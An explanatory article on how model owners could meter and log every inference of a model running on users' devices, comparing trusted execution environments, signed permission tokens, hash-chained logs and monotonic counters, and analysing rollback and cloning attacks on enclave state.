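# Tracing every inference of a model on user devices: trusted execution environments and cryptographic methods

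## What does it take to trace every inference on someone else's device?

Inference is the use of a trained machine-learning model. A computer combines an input from a person or program with the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, fixed in training) to produce an output. An inference call is one request and its full response. A language model generates its response one fragment at a time, and each fragment requires a forward pass through the weights, so a call that produces a page of text involves several hundred passes. Tracing inference means keeping a record of the calls for the model's owner, the party that made the model and holds rights in it.

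How hard it is to trace every inference depends mostly on where the model's weights are. A company that serves its model over an API keeps the weights on its own servers. Users must send a request there to get an answer, so the company can log every call. *TinyMLOps* (2022), a paper on running models on phones, sensors and other small devices, calls per-query billing "trivial" in this setup and gives the example of Google's image-recognition service, which charged $1.50 per thousand requests.

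Once users download a model's weights, they can run the model offline in any software, without anyone being notified. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, puts this loss of visibility first among the misuse risks of published weights: the developer cannot monitor deployments, spot patterns of abuse or attribute an incident to a source. The developer also cannot recall weights that others have copied. The same problem arises, on fewer machines, when a vendor gives weights to a single paying customer.

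### Who wants the trace

One reason to trace inferences is to charge for them. A developer who has paid to train a model may want a fee per use even when the user supplies the electricity and the processor. *TinyMLOps* suggests prepaid packages, in which the customer buys a certain number of calls and the application counts them and stops at the limit. The paper adds that doing this securely, offline and on untrusted hardware is not trivial, and that anyone who obtains the model's weights can avoid paying.

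Another reason to trace inferences is to enforce licence terms. Meta's licence for its Llama models withholds permission from firms with more than 700 million monthly users, but Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) point out in *OML* that Meta can enforce this only if it can recognise its model inside someone else's product. Some schemes enforce a licence per machine or per user rather than per call. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposed standard for AI on users' devices, ties the weights to one machine by encrypting their key so that only that machine's hardware can decrypt it. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) ties the weights to a person. Every user receives the same scrambled model, and the owner issues each user a separate key and a small credential file. Either scheme lets the owner control who runs the model,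 but issuing a key does not show the owner how often the model runs afterwards.

The third motive is safety, which governments may share with the model's owner. An API provider can watch for abuse, limit the rate of requests and close an account. Tse and colleagues observe that the provider loses all of these controls once the model is published. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act apply to the training run and don't cover inference, and asks how oversight would work if it regulated inference calls instead. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms in that survey are already supported by commercial technology in production. But the ratings are based on evidence from large commercial providers, and Ansari treats models on consumer hardware as a gap in their coverage.

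### Four tools

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, or recover an input from its hash except by guessing. A log can therefore store the hash of a prompt instead of the prompt itself. If the user later reveals the prompt, anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the log.

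A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one that the signer keeps secret and one that the signer publishes. The signer uses the secret key to compute a signature on a message, and anyone can use the public key to verify it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key signed that exact message, but it gives no information about unsigned messages.

Encryption makes data unreadable without a key. It works well for data stored on a disk or sent over a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before computing on it, which leaves it unencrypted in memory. For this reason, the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) calls protecting data in use "the new frontier".

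The consortium, an industry body, promotes a hardware answer to that gap: the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. The hardware can also sign a statement of which code runs in the isolated program, or enclave, so that a distant party can check it before sending any secrets. This is called remote attestation. A Confidential Computing Consortium (2022) white paper recommends TEEs to organisations that handle sensitive data and want to keep intruders out. For tracing on user devices, the TEE must instead guard against the person who holds the machine. TEEs already do this in film distribution, where they keep viewers from copying what their own devices play.

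### What the log should hold, and what makes it good

At a minimum, a log can hold a count of inferences, which is enough for billing. Timestamps let the owner set monthly limits and see bursts of activity. Hashes of inputs and outputs let the owner and the user settle later disputes about what the model wrote. The owner can judge whether a call broke a safety rule only by reading the full text, which many users chose local inference to keep private. *TinyMLOps* makes a similar point about telemetry in general. The main attraction of running a model on the device is that no data has to leave it, and regular reports to the cloud remove that benefit.

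The log should have four properties. It should be complete, with an entry for every call. It should be true, so that each entry matches a call that took place as described. It should be fresh, meaning that the owner sees the current log and not an earlier copy that the user has substituted. It should also be private, so that the owner learns no more than the log's purpose requires.

A true log is easy to mistake for a complete one. Suppose a hospital makes a thousand calls and hands over nine hundred entries, each accurate and properly signed. The log is true but incomplete. If the owner uses it for billing, they lose a tenth of the fee and may accept that. If they use it for safety, the log may be nearly useless, because the hundred missing calls are not a random sample. A user who means harm has the most reason to keep a call out of the log.

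### The OML definition

Cheng and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) state the problem formally. They want models to be "open, monetizable, and loyal" (OML). Open means that users download the model and run it locally, monetizable means that the owner can charge for use, and loyal means that the owner can refuse uses it considers unsafe.

Let M be the original model and x an input. The owner publishes a transformed version of M, called M.oml, which takes x together with a permission token

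p = σ(h(x), k).

Here h(x) is a form of the input that hides its content. The 2024 text describes it as an encrypted version, but a hash would also work. The owner's secret key is k, and σ is the procedure, such as a digital signature, that makes the token p from h(x) and k. The user sends h(x) to the owner, receives p, and runs M.oml locally on x and p. The owner can record each h(x) as it arrives, and these records form the log.

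The definition requires four properties. Authorisation means the owner decides for each input whether the model may run. Fidelity means that with a valid token, M.oml gives the same answer as M. Protection means that without a token the answer is poor, and that a user cannot easily build another program that comes close to M's answers on all inputs. Bounded overhead means these controls add little to the resources needed to run M. An attacker can try to defeat protection in two ways, and the abstract of the 2025 version of *OML* names a defence against each: "permission forgery resistance", so that nobody can make tokens without k, and "model extraction resistance", so that nobody can get a freely usable M out of M.oml.

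In that abstract, *OML* also claims to be the first to introduce and formalise the problem. The formal definitions may well be new, but the idea is older. *MLCapsule* (2018) already offered providers a choice between a prepaid counter inside an enclave and a signature on a function of each query. Six of *OML*'s twelve authors belong to the Sentient Foundation, which promotes a blockchain platform where owners would grant such permissions and collect the fees. This affiliation is a reason for caution about the paper's claims of practicality, but it matters less for the definition, which anyone can examine directly.

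The token depends only on x and k, which is a weakness for tracing because a user who has a token for x can run x again later. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the second run may give a different answer, but the owner will still have seen only one request. A user may also request a token and never run the call, so the log of requests records authorised inputs rather than actual calls. The owner could sign a single-use number along with the input, but then part of the device must store the numbers it has already accepted, and the user must not be able to erase them.

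A language model runs a separate forward pass for each fragment of its response. If M.oml protects a single pass, a response of five hundred fragments needs five hundred tokens and as many exchanges with the owner, which would be very slow over most networks. If one token covers the whole call, the protected program must also include the loop that runs the passes. Otherwise the user could obtain a token for a harmless question and feed in a different one halfway through.

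### Why a check in front of the model fails

The obvious way to build M.oml is to put a signature check in front of M. The program reads x and p, verifies p with the owner's public key, and runs M only if the signature is valid. To also log calls, the programmer adds a line that writes an entry before the program returns the answer.

Cheng and colleagues describe this construction in order to reject it. Users cannot forge a token, but they don't need to, because the program is a file on their own disk that they can edit. They can delete the check, change it so that it always succeeds, or load the weights into free software that never contained a check. They can also delete the line that writes the log. Under the definition, the construction therefore resists forgery but does not resist extraction at all.

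Encrypting the weights on disk does not prevent unlogged runs. The program must decrypt the weights to run, so the key has to be in the program or within its reach, and a user who can read the program can find it. A user who doesn't find the key can still copy the weights from memory once the program has decrypted them. More elaborate software can make the search tedious, but the user already has everything needed for an unlogged run.

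### Completeness needs exclusivity

A log is true if every call in it took place, and complete if it includes every call that took place. Signatures make false entries hard to add, but they don't help with completeness, because a call that left no entry also left nothing to verify. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a given output came from a given model without disclosing anything else, but it too covers only a call that someone chose to report.

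If the user can compute M(x) without going through the logging code, he can add to C without adding to L. So a log can be complete against an unwilling user only if every way of running the model goes through the code that logs it. We call this condition exclusivity. It is also very nearly sufficient. If every run passes through code that writes an entry before it releases the answer, every answer has an entry. The entry must then survive on the device and eventually reach the owner.

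Exclusivity can hold only if the user lacks the weights in readable form or cannot perform some step of the computation alone. Computing M(x) is ordinary arithmetic, mostly the multiplication of large tables of numbers, so anyone with the weights, the input and a computer can do it, and the user already has the input and the computer. An enclave keeps the weights from the user by holding the decrypted copy where the rest of the device cannot read it. An owner can withhold a step by keeping back a few layers of the model, or the only key that decrypts its results. Schemes often combine the two protections, but a scheme with neither cannot give a complete log, however well it signs and stores its entries.

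A model that satisfies exclusivity is not open-weight as Tse and colleagues define the term, which requires that a model's parameters be publicly available for download. It runs on the user's device, but the user cannot freely inspect it. The benefits they list for open-weight models, such as outside audits, research on a model's internals and adaptation to neglected languages, depend largely on people being able to read and change the parameters. Cheng and colleagues accept that their format gives up some transparency.

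A user can also get around exclusivity by saving the answers from properly logged calls and training a second model to imitate the first. Calls to the imitation will never appear in any log, and if it is good enough, the owner can no longer trace the inferences that matter. This is why the definition of protection covers programs that come close to M as well as exact copies. For one of their constructions, Cheng and colleagues give the attacker's cost as the price per query times the number of queries, plus the cost of training. The owner sets the price, and the queries appear in the log, where a very large number of them may look suspicious.

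### The adversary

Everything above depends on what the user can do. When the device is in his hands, we have to assume that he administers it and can replace the operating system, read and alter ordinary memory, run a program one instruction at a time, restore an earlier copy of the disk, set the clock to any date and cut the network. Cheng and colleagues make a similar assumption for a model inside a TEE, where the attacker can see all memory outside the enclave, the processor's cache, the network traffic and whatever passes in and out of the enclave. The user can also open the case, attach instruments to the circuit board and take as long as he likes, without the physical security of a data centre to stop him. Threat models for confidential computing generally exclude sophisticated physical attacks of this kind. We still assume that the user cannot break standard cryptography, does not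 know the owner's secret key and was not involved in making the chip.

Ansari's survey treats the developer, the deployer, the end user and the person who modifies the model as separate roles, and an overseer can often rely on one of them to monitor another. On a private device, the last three are the same person, so the overseer loses this option.

Most users will never attach a probe to their device. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open model into four groups: ordinary users who rely on off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. They point out that a capable team can strip a model of its safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Logging can be defeated the same way. If one person extracts the weights from one device and posts them, every later call to that copy goes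 unlogged, on any machine. A user who tampers with his own log removes only his own entries, and the model's owner may notice the gap. Protection for the weights therefore has to withstand the most capable person who will ever hold a device that contains them, even if nearly everyone else is willing to pay and have their use logged.

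## How does a trusted execution environment count and log each call?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can keep a complete log by ensuring that only the program that counts calls can run the model. The owner encrypts the weights so that only this program can decrypt them on the user's device. If the user removes the counting code, the program is no longer the same one and cannot get the key. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of language models on servers, compares TEEs with altering the model and with computing on encrypted data, and finds that TEEs are the only practical protection at present.

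*MLCapsule* describes the protocol for a user's device in the most detail. It was built for image classifiers on SGX, the TEE that Intel introduced with its Skylake processors.

### Getting the weights into the enclave

The user first downloads the owner's enclave program and an ordinary application that starts the enclave, passes it inputs and manages its files. The user can write this application himself, because the weights stay safe even if it is faulty or malicious. The enclave program contains no secrets yet, so he can also read it before running it and check what it would send to the owner.

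When the enclave starts, the processor hashes the code and data in it. This hash, called the measurement, identifies the program and changes if even one instruction changes. The program then generates a key pair, keeps the secret key sk in the enclave's memory and outputs the public key pk. The hardware signs a report that covers the measurement, the program's input and its output, which includes pk. Anyone who verifies the report learns that a genuine chip ran this exact program and that the program produced pk. On SGX, the signature does not identify the chip, because Intel uses a group signature that any genuine chip could have made. An owner who wants to tell devices apart must therefore use pk.

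The enclave makes its own key pair, so nobody has to deliver a secret to it. *RFC 9334*, a 2023 architecture for remote attestation from the internet standards body IETF, discusses this approach for the keys that devices use to sign their reports. A secret generated on the device never has to leave it, but someone must make sure that an attacker doesn't get his own public key endorsed instead. The same danger applies to pk, and the signed report removes it.

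The owner now checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker, that the measurement matches the published program, and that the report is fresh, since someone may have compromised the device after it produced an old report. The IETF document compares three ways to establish freshness. A timestamp requires roughly synchronised clocks. A nonce, a random value that the owner sends and the device must include in its report, works without clocks but requires an extra round trip, and the owner must store it for a while. An epoch ID is a value that a distributor periodically broadcasts to all parties and that the device includes in its report, but an attacker who delays the broadcasts can make an old report look fresh. The nonce is the best choice here because the user can set his own device's clock, and an owner who checks each device separately has little need of a broadcast.

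Trusting a report that passes these checks still requires trusting the chip maker's work. In a comparison of ways to verify inference, *FlashProve-Next* (2026) states that attestation moves the trust to the vendor's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, such as timing patterns that leak secrets.

If the owner is satisfied, he sends the weights W in encrypted form, c = Enc(pk, W). The user can copy c but cannot read it. The enclave decrypts c with sk and then seals the weights, meaning that it encrypts them again under a key that the processor derives from a root key in the chip and the enclave's identity. After a restart, only the same enclave on the same device can derive this key again. The application saves the sealed file on the ordinary disk, and the user gains nothing by copying it to another machine. In *Confidential Deep Learning*, VanNostrand, Kyriazis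 and colleagues (2019) recommend a separate key for every pairing of device and model, so that one leaked key exposes only one copy.

### Checking, running and counting

To run a call, the application loads the sealed weights and passes them to the enclave with the input. In the prepaid mode of *MLCapsule*, the owner sets a limit during setup and the enclave keeps a counter. If the counter exceeds the limit, the enclave returns an error. Otherwise it runs the model and raises the counter by one. This addresses the problem of prepaid packages that *TinyMLOps* later described as "not trivial", and it needs no connection after setup. However, the customer cannot buy a few more calls whenever he wants.

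The paper has the enclave output the result and perhaps update its sealed state, but doesn't specify the order. The order matters because if the enclave releases the answer first, the user can read it and cut the power before the enclave saves the new count. The enclave should therefore save the count before releasing the answer. If the power fails between the two steps, the user loses a call he has paid for, so the error favours the model's owner. Language models usually display a response as they generate it, so the enclave has to record the call before it releases the first word and can add a hash of the whole response only at the end.

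Even when the count is saved, it is on the user's disk, and the paper acknowledges that SGX alone does not stop the user from restoring an earlier sealed copy with a lower count.

*MLCapsule* also has an online mode. The user sends the owner a hash of the input, the owner signs the hash, and the enclave runs the model only if it receives a valid signature. The hash is collision-resistant, meaning the user cannot find two inputs with the same hash, so each signature is valid for only one input.

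Because the enclave processes unencrypted inputs, it can also check for abuse without sending anything to the owner. The researchers tested this with Prada, which detects users who query a model to train a copy of it. Prada compares each new input with earlier ones it has stored. With 3,000 stored inputs, the check took 35 milliseconds for small images of handwritten digits and 2.2 seconds for larger images of traffic signs. The enclave could refuse further calls after Prada raised an alarm, which would make it harder to build a copy, whose calls no log can record.

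### What the security theorem covers

The theorem in *MLCapsule* is about keeping the weights secret. The system has "model secrecy" if no efficient attacker can distinguish it, except with negligible advantage, from a simulation that has no access to the weights and can only query the model, as an API customer can. The attacker could then learn nothing from the enclave that he couldn't learn by querying the model on a server.

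The proof assumes that the encryption is indistinguishable under chosen-plaintext attack, meaning that an attacker who picks two messages and receives an encryption of one of them cannot tell which it was. It also assumes that attestation is unforgeable, meaning that nobody can produce a valid report for a run that never took place.

The proof works by replacing the real system with the simulation piece by piece. If attestation is unforgeable, the pk in a valid report came from the enclave and the user does not have sk. The user's calls can then be answered directly from the model, because the enclave would have given the same answers. The next step is to replace the encrypted weights with an encryption of zero. A user who noticed the change could break the encryption, which the first assumption rules out. After that step, the answers the user has received are the only things he holds that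 depend on the weights.

This is most of what exclusivity requires, as long as the hardware behaves like the ideal hardware in the proof. The theorem doesn't guarantee the count, because its definition of secrecy has no counter and allows the user as many queries as he can make. The theorem also assumes that the user can't reach the enclave's state, but on real SGX machines the sealed state is stored on his disk. It doesn't cover side channels either.

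A smaller gap is that the user in the formal game can choose the inputs but cannot alter the encrypted weights before they enter the enclave. A real user could tamper with them and study how the answers change, so an implementation needs encryption that detects tampering, as SGX's sealing does.

### The cost in 2018

The researchers timed the system on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7-6700 processor and averaged over 100 runs.

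| | In the enclave | Outside it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (image classifier) | 1,145 ms | 736 ms | 1.6 |
| MobileNet (image classifier) | 427 ms | 197 ms | 2.2 |
| One dense layer, 4096×4096 | 96.8 ms | 4.6 ms | 21 |

In a dense layer, every input number connects to every output number, and each connection has its own weight. The poor result for this layer probably comes from how the system handled weights. At every call, the enclave copied in the sealed weights, decrypted them, computed and discarded them. A dense layer uses each weight only once per input, whereas a convolutional layer, the main component of both image classifiers, applies a small set of weights at many positions in the image, so decrypting them takes little work compared with the arithmetic. The researchers suspected the compiler, which could speed up ordinary code more than code containing SGX functions. With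 the compiler's optimisation switched off, the ratio was only about 3, at 128 milliseconds against 41. The two explanations are compatible, because optimising the arithmetic leaves decryption as a larger share of the total.

An SGX enclave of that generation also had only 90 MB of memory for the application. The dense layer's weights took up 64 MB, and a sealed copy of the same size pushed the total over the limit. The layer took a second to run until the researchers changed the program to decrypt the weights in 2 MB pieces.

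Language models consist largely of dense layers and run through them again for every token they generate. At the rate in the table, a model with a billion dense-layer weights would need almost six seconds per token. An enclave for a language model also has to keep the decrypted weights in memory between calls, which was impossible with 90 MB. Cheng and colleagues point out that newer TEEs such as Intel's TDX can use the machine's whole memory. The 2018 timings therefore don't show how fast current TEEs are.

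### Releasing the key session by session

Most phones have Arm processors, which don't have SGX. Their TEE, TrustZone, splits the processor into a normal world for Android and its apps and a secure world for sensitive code. VanNostrand and colleagues found that the secure world's software left about 7 MB for an application, so a model would have to be loaded one layer at a time. They estimated from measurements on a Raspberry Pi that this would add 33 milliseconds to the 8.2 milliseconds that LeNet, a tiny digit classifier, normally takes. The estimate may be far too high, because they multiplied the time to decrypt one block by the number of bytes in the model. If a block holds the usual 16 bytes, decryption takes about 2 milliseconds rather than 31.

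*OFFLINE MODEL GUARD* (Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues, 2020) runs the model in an enclave in ordinary memory instead of TrustZone's small secure world. The system reserves a region of that memory for one processor core, and TrustZone blocks access from the rest of the phone. The enclave attests to the model's owner and sends its public key. The owner uses that key and a nonce to derive a key, K_U, for this enclave and this version of the model. The owner then sends the model encrypted under K_U, and the enclave keeps it in the phone's unprotected storage. To start, the enclave must get K_U from the owner, who can withhold it if, for example, the licence has expired. Once the enclave has the key, it decrypts the model and answers queries without further contact. Between queries, the processor core returns to the operating system while the memory stays locked.

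The owner therefore sees one request per session. A user who leaves the enclave running can make thousands of calls on a single release of the key. This suits a monthly licence but doesn't count calls. To limit calls, the owner could have the enclave program count them in memory and erase the key and the decrypted model after, say, a hundred answers. The counter would not have to survive a restart, because the enclave would have to request the key from the owner again after each one. The device would have to connect to the owner at least once every hundred calls.

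The prototype, which recognised spoken commands, ran on a development board because most phone makers restrict access to TrustZone. It took 387 milliseconds to process a hundred one-second recordings, compared with 379 without protection, and its accuracy was 75 per cent in both cases. The gap is probably small partly because the enclave decrypts the model once per session rather than at every call. But the model was only 49 kB, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

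Bayerl and colleagues also treat tracking a user across sessions as an attack to prevent, so an owner who added a log would work against one of the design's aims. Their per-enclave key is a possible precedent for using TEEs to tie licensed weights to a device, which *Separating Intelligence from Inference* presents as novel, as far as its authors know.

### Permission tokens and repeated calls

Cheng and colleagues run the permission check inside a TEE because it fails in ordinary software. The owner encrypts the model and the checking program so that only the enclave can decrypt them, supplies the public key that verifies permission tokens, and publishes the measurement. The user gets the token p = σ(h(x), k) from the owner as before and passes it into the enclave with x. If p is invalid, the enclave returns a refusal or noise. If p is valid, the enclave decrypts the weights, runs the model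 and encrypts everything again before it exits.

The check is the same "if" statement that a user could delete when the model was unprotected. The user can still delete it from their copy of the program, but the altered copy has a different measurement and never receives the key. The enclave program can also cap the number of queries or follow access rules that the owner publishes on a blockchain. Decrypting the weights at every call, as a literal reading would require, would bring back the overhead that made the dense layer so slow in 2018. A practical version would leave the weights decrypted inside the enclave and check only the token each time.

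The token is still bound only to the input, so it traces only the first use of each input. The online mode of *MLCapsule* has the same weakness. This hardly matters for an image classifier, since the same picture gets the same label, which the user could have saved. With a language model, a user could obtain one token for the prompt "write a short story" and generate a thousand different stories, with only one entry in the owner's log.

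A fresh random value from the enclave repairs this. For each call, the enclave draws a random number r and sends it to the owner with h(x). The owner signs both:

p = σ((h(x), r), k).

The enclave checks that p matches the r it has in memory, erases r, and runs the model once. If the user presents p again, the check fails because the enclave has already drawn a new r. The enclave has to keep r in memory only while the call is pending, and if the user restarts the device, r is lost and p no longer works. If the owner chose the numbers instead, the enclave would need a permanent list of the ones it had accepted. The random number has to come from hardware that the user cannot influence, or he could make the enclave draw the same r twice.

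The owner's log has a line for every run. Abandoned requests also leave lines, so the log can overcount runs but not undercount them.

### A log of three calls

When the enclave works offline, it has to write the log itself. Let entry number i be

E_i = (i, t_i, h(x_i), H(E_{i−1})),

where i is the counter, t_i the time, h(x_i) a hash of the input and H(E_{i−1}) a hash of the previous entry. The enclave signs each entry with a secret key that never leaves it. Here is a log of three calls, with invented hashes cut to four characters. The last column is not part of the entry; anyone can compute it.

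| Counter | Time | Hash of input | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | 7c1e | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | 09:04 | 03bd | a41f | 5e90 |
| 3 | 09:31 | e882 | 5e90 | c2d7 |

If the user deletes the second entry, the counter jumps from 1 to 3, and the third entry still refers to the hash 5e90, although the entry now before it has the hash a41f. If he instead changes the time in the second entry to 11:04, the enclave's signature on it no longer verifies, and the entry's hash no longer matches the 5e90 in the third entry. He cannot repair either log, because he would have to sign the new entries and the key is in the enclave.

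Signatures and counters alone would catch both of these changes. The chain also makes the latest hash depend on every entry before it, so an owner who has stored only c2d7 can check a complete log of any length against it. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), which designs a log for systems where language models use outside tools, arranges the hashes in a tree. An auditor can then confirm that one entry is in the log without recomputing the rest, using about twenty hashes for a million entries. The paper's guarantee holds only if the hash function resists collisions and someone exports the latest hash and keeps it outside the system.

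The second condition matters a great deal on a user's device. If the user deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid log, with correct signatures and no gap. The owner can detect the deletion only if he has already received c2d7 or knows from another source that the counter reached 3.

The enclave must also compute the input hash itself. If the application outside did so, the user could run one prompt and log the hash of another. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) follows this rule in its design for models that score grant applications. The enclave hashes the full input, including the hidden instructions to the model, and then hashes the output. It signs the record with a key it generated for the session, which the attestation report certifies. An outside timestamping authority supplies the time, which is sensible when the device's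 owner can change its clock but requires a connection. An enclave with no connection and no protected clock can prove the order of the calls but not when they happened. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* proposes a chained record for inference on users' own devices, and adds a device identifier and hashes of the response and the weights.

The signature can be trusted only because the user cannot access the signing key. *FlashProve-Next* rejects signed receipts from companies that serve models over an API, because the signer is the party whose honesty is in doubt. A log signed by ordinary software on the user's device would be untrustworthy for the same reason.

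### Asking the owner or counting offline

With online authorisation, the owner logs each call before the model answers. The user cannot delete entries from this log, and the owner can refuse a call, change the rules at short notice or cut off a suspicious device. However, every call needs a working connection and must wait for a round trip to the owner's server. If that server goes down, every copy of the model stops working.

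The round trip to request authorisation matters less for longer calls. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* puts the delay of cloud services at 100 to 800 milliseconds, most of it spent on the network. The speech recogniser of Bayerl and colleagues needs about 4 milliseconds per recording, so asking permission would take at least 25 times as long as recognising the speech. A large language model on a good personal computer might generate ten fragments of text a second, so a response of 500 fragments would take 50 seconds. One round trip at the start, even a slow one, would add less than 2 per cent. The delay is therefore a weak argument against online authorisation for language models, provided that one authorisation token covers the whole response. The stronger objections are that the model no longer works on a plane or in a sealed-off network, and that the owner learns when each call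 takes place, even if he sees only a hash of its content.

Offline counting removes these objections, because the enclave enforces the limit by itself and the owner learns nothing until he receives the log. But he cannot withdraw permission before the package runs out, and until then the counter and the log stay on the user's device.

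## What stops the user from resetting the counter or withholding the log?

An offline enclave saves its counter and log in a sealed file. Sealing keeps the user from reading or altering the file, but it doesn't show whether the file is the latest version. All versions open with the same key, and the processor keeps no record of which came last. Chockler and Gotsman point out that a TEE protects a program only while it runs. Once the power is off, an attacker can restore an older version of the stored state without leaving a trace.

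Suppose a customer buys 1,000 calls. On the first day he copies the sealed file, in which the counter is at 0. He makes his 1,000 calls, shuts down the enclave, puts the copy back and restarts the enclave. The copy is still valid, so the enclave accepts it and answers another 1,000 calls. This is called a rollback attack, and it requires no more skill than copying a file. The log also returns to its first-day state, with every signature intact. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bank customer who spends the 300 in his account, restores the old file and spends the money again.

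### Two enclaves side by side

The user can also multiply his allowance without restoring old state. SGX lets the operating system start as many enclaves from one program as the machine has room for. These enclaves share a measurement, so they derive the same sealing key and can all open the same file. The user can start two from the file with the counter at 0 and send 1,000 calls to each. NEC Laboratories Europe describes the same attack on a service that allows three password guesses per account, where every extra enclave gives the attacker more guesses.

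*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) explains that SGX prevents an attacker from copying the memory of a running enclave but cannot distinguish two enclaves running the same program on the same machine, as Intel acknowledges. The paper examines 72 SGX applications and finds 14 that an attacker could exploit by cloning, including three that already used a hardware counter against rollback. None of the seven machine-learning systems in the sample was vulnerable, but this is weak evidence that metering is safe, because the study counted only attacks that benefit the attacker, and a user would benefit from getting around a prepaid limit.

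The same group built CloneBuster, a clone detector for cloud servers. Each enclave fills a chosen part of the processor's cache with its own data and measures how long the data takes to read back. A clone uses the same part of the cache and pushes the data out, which slows the reads. The detector's F1 score, which penalises both missed clones and false alarms, reached 0.99. On a private device, though, the user decides when each enclave runs and may be able to avoid detection by running the clones one at a time.

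### Counters that only go up

A monotonic counter is a number in hardware that software can raise but never lower. The enclave raises the counter and writes the new value into its sealed file. When it restarts, it compares the counter with the number in the file. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) uses this method for server applications. If the hardware counter is higher than the number in the file, the program treats this as a possible rollback and halts.

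If the enclave checks the counter only when it starts, two enclaves started from the same file will both pass. It should therefore raise the counter before every answer and check that the new value is exactly one higher than the last value it read. If two clones start with the counter at 0 and the first raises it to 1, the second will then raise it to 2 and stop, because the new value should have been 1.

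A plain prepaid limit allows a simpler design, in which the hardware counter counts the calls directly. The sealed file holds only the counter's starting value and the number of calls the customer bought. This file never changes, so restoring an old copy does not reset the count, and all clones share one allowance. A log of what the calls contained still needs a file that changes.

The counter must also survive tampering. Matetic and colleagues found that SGX kept its counters in flash memory outside the processor, and that a user could delete them all by reinstalling Intel's platform software or removing the BIOS battery. An enclave must therefore refuse to run if its counter is missing. If it treats a missing counter as a first start, the user gets a new package for free.

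Many phones have a better place for the counter, the replay-protected memory block in their storage chip. The chip shares a secret key with the phone's secure world. Each write carries an authentication code computed from this key, the data and the current value of the chip's write counter, which the chip raises after accepting the write. If the user replays a recorded write, the chip rejects it because its counter value is out of date. For a read, the secure world sends a random number that the chip must include in its authenticated reply, so the secure world can reject an old reply.

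Hartono and colleagues compare the overhead of four kinds of counter. The last column below applies their usage limits to a device that makes 1,000 calls a day.

| Counter | Time for one update | Updates before exhaustion | Life at 1,000 calls a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX platform counter | 80–250 ms | 1.05 million | 2.9 years |
| TPM, a security chip in PCs | about 25 ms | 300,000 to 1.4 million | 10 months to 3.8 years |
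| Replay-protected storage | 20 ms | 4.3 billion | over 11,000 years |
| Group of four machines (ROTE) | 1–3 ms | unlimited | unlimited |

Other measurements of the SGX counter are slightly lower. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) reports 60 ms, and *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reports 13 updates a second, or about 77 ms each.

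These delays matter more for fast models than for slow ones. The image classifier MobileNet took 427 ms per call inside the enclave of *MLCapsule*. An SGX counter would add 19 to 59 per cent to that, and replay-protected storage less than 5 per cent. For a language model that takes 50 seconds to write a response, a 250 ms update adds 0.5 per cent. The bigger problem with SGX counters is that updates wear out the memory that stores them. Matetic and colleagues calculated that an enclave updating every 250 ms would wear out the memory within days, though at one update a minute it would last two years.

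Small, fast models are harder to meter. The speech recogniser of Bayerl and colleagues needs about 4 ms per recording, so adding a 20 ms counter update to each would make it take six times as long. *CRISP* can combine several updates into one increment, but the user can roll those updates back until the increment happens. Raising the counter once before each block of, say, ten calls is safer for metering. If the enclave restarts partway through a block, the user loses the remaining calls.

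### When the power fails between two writes

Each call requires two writes, one to the log and one to the hardware counter. If the enclave writes the log first and the power fails before it updates the counter, the log is one step ahead of the counter. *CRISP* writes in this order, and after such a crash the program will not start.

Saving the file before raising the counter has a worse flaw when the file holds a log. Suppose the counter is at 40. The user sends a harmless prompt, the enclave saves file 41 with that prompt in the log, and the user cuts the power before the counter moves. He restarts from file 40, which still matches the counter, and sends a harmful prompt. The enclave saves a different file 41, raises the counter to 41 and releases the answer. The user then puts back the first file 41, which matches the counter but logs the harmless prompt in place of the harmful one.

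Raising the counter first prevents this, because the hardware reaches 41 only once and only one file can carry that number. But if the power fails before the enclave saves the file, the counter will be ahead of the file, and the enclave can't distinguish this from a rollback. It has to stop until the owner lets it restart, so an honest user on a long flight would lose the model until he lands.

The owner could refund calls lost in crashes, but a user can fake a crash by cutting the device's power after reading most of a response. Limiting refunds to ten per thousand calls would cap the owner's loss at 1 per cent. If the log is also used for safety, a refund should cancel the charge but leave the log entry in place.

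### Keys that work a limited number of times

A security chip can enforce the limit itself if it holds a key that works only a fixed number of times. *Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects* (Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006) proposed this for the TPM. The issuer encrypts a key for one particular TPM and attaches a condition that names a counter and a permitted range of values. Before each use, the TPM increments the counter and checks that it is still in range.

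This requires a separate counter for each key, but TPMs of that time had to provide only four, and only one of those could be used between reboots. The researchers therefore kept the counters on the ordinary disk, arranged in a tree of hashes, and stored only the top hash in the TPM. Any change to a counter changes the top hash, so the TPM would detect an old value. They estimated that each use would take 1.7 seconds with room for four billion counters. However, the scheme needed a command that no TPM had. *Hashtree Plugin for Virtual Monotonic Counters* (Tate, 2012) later implemented the tree in software.

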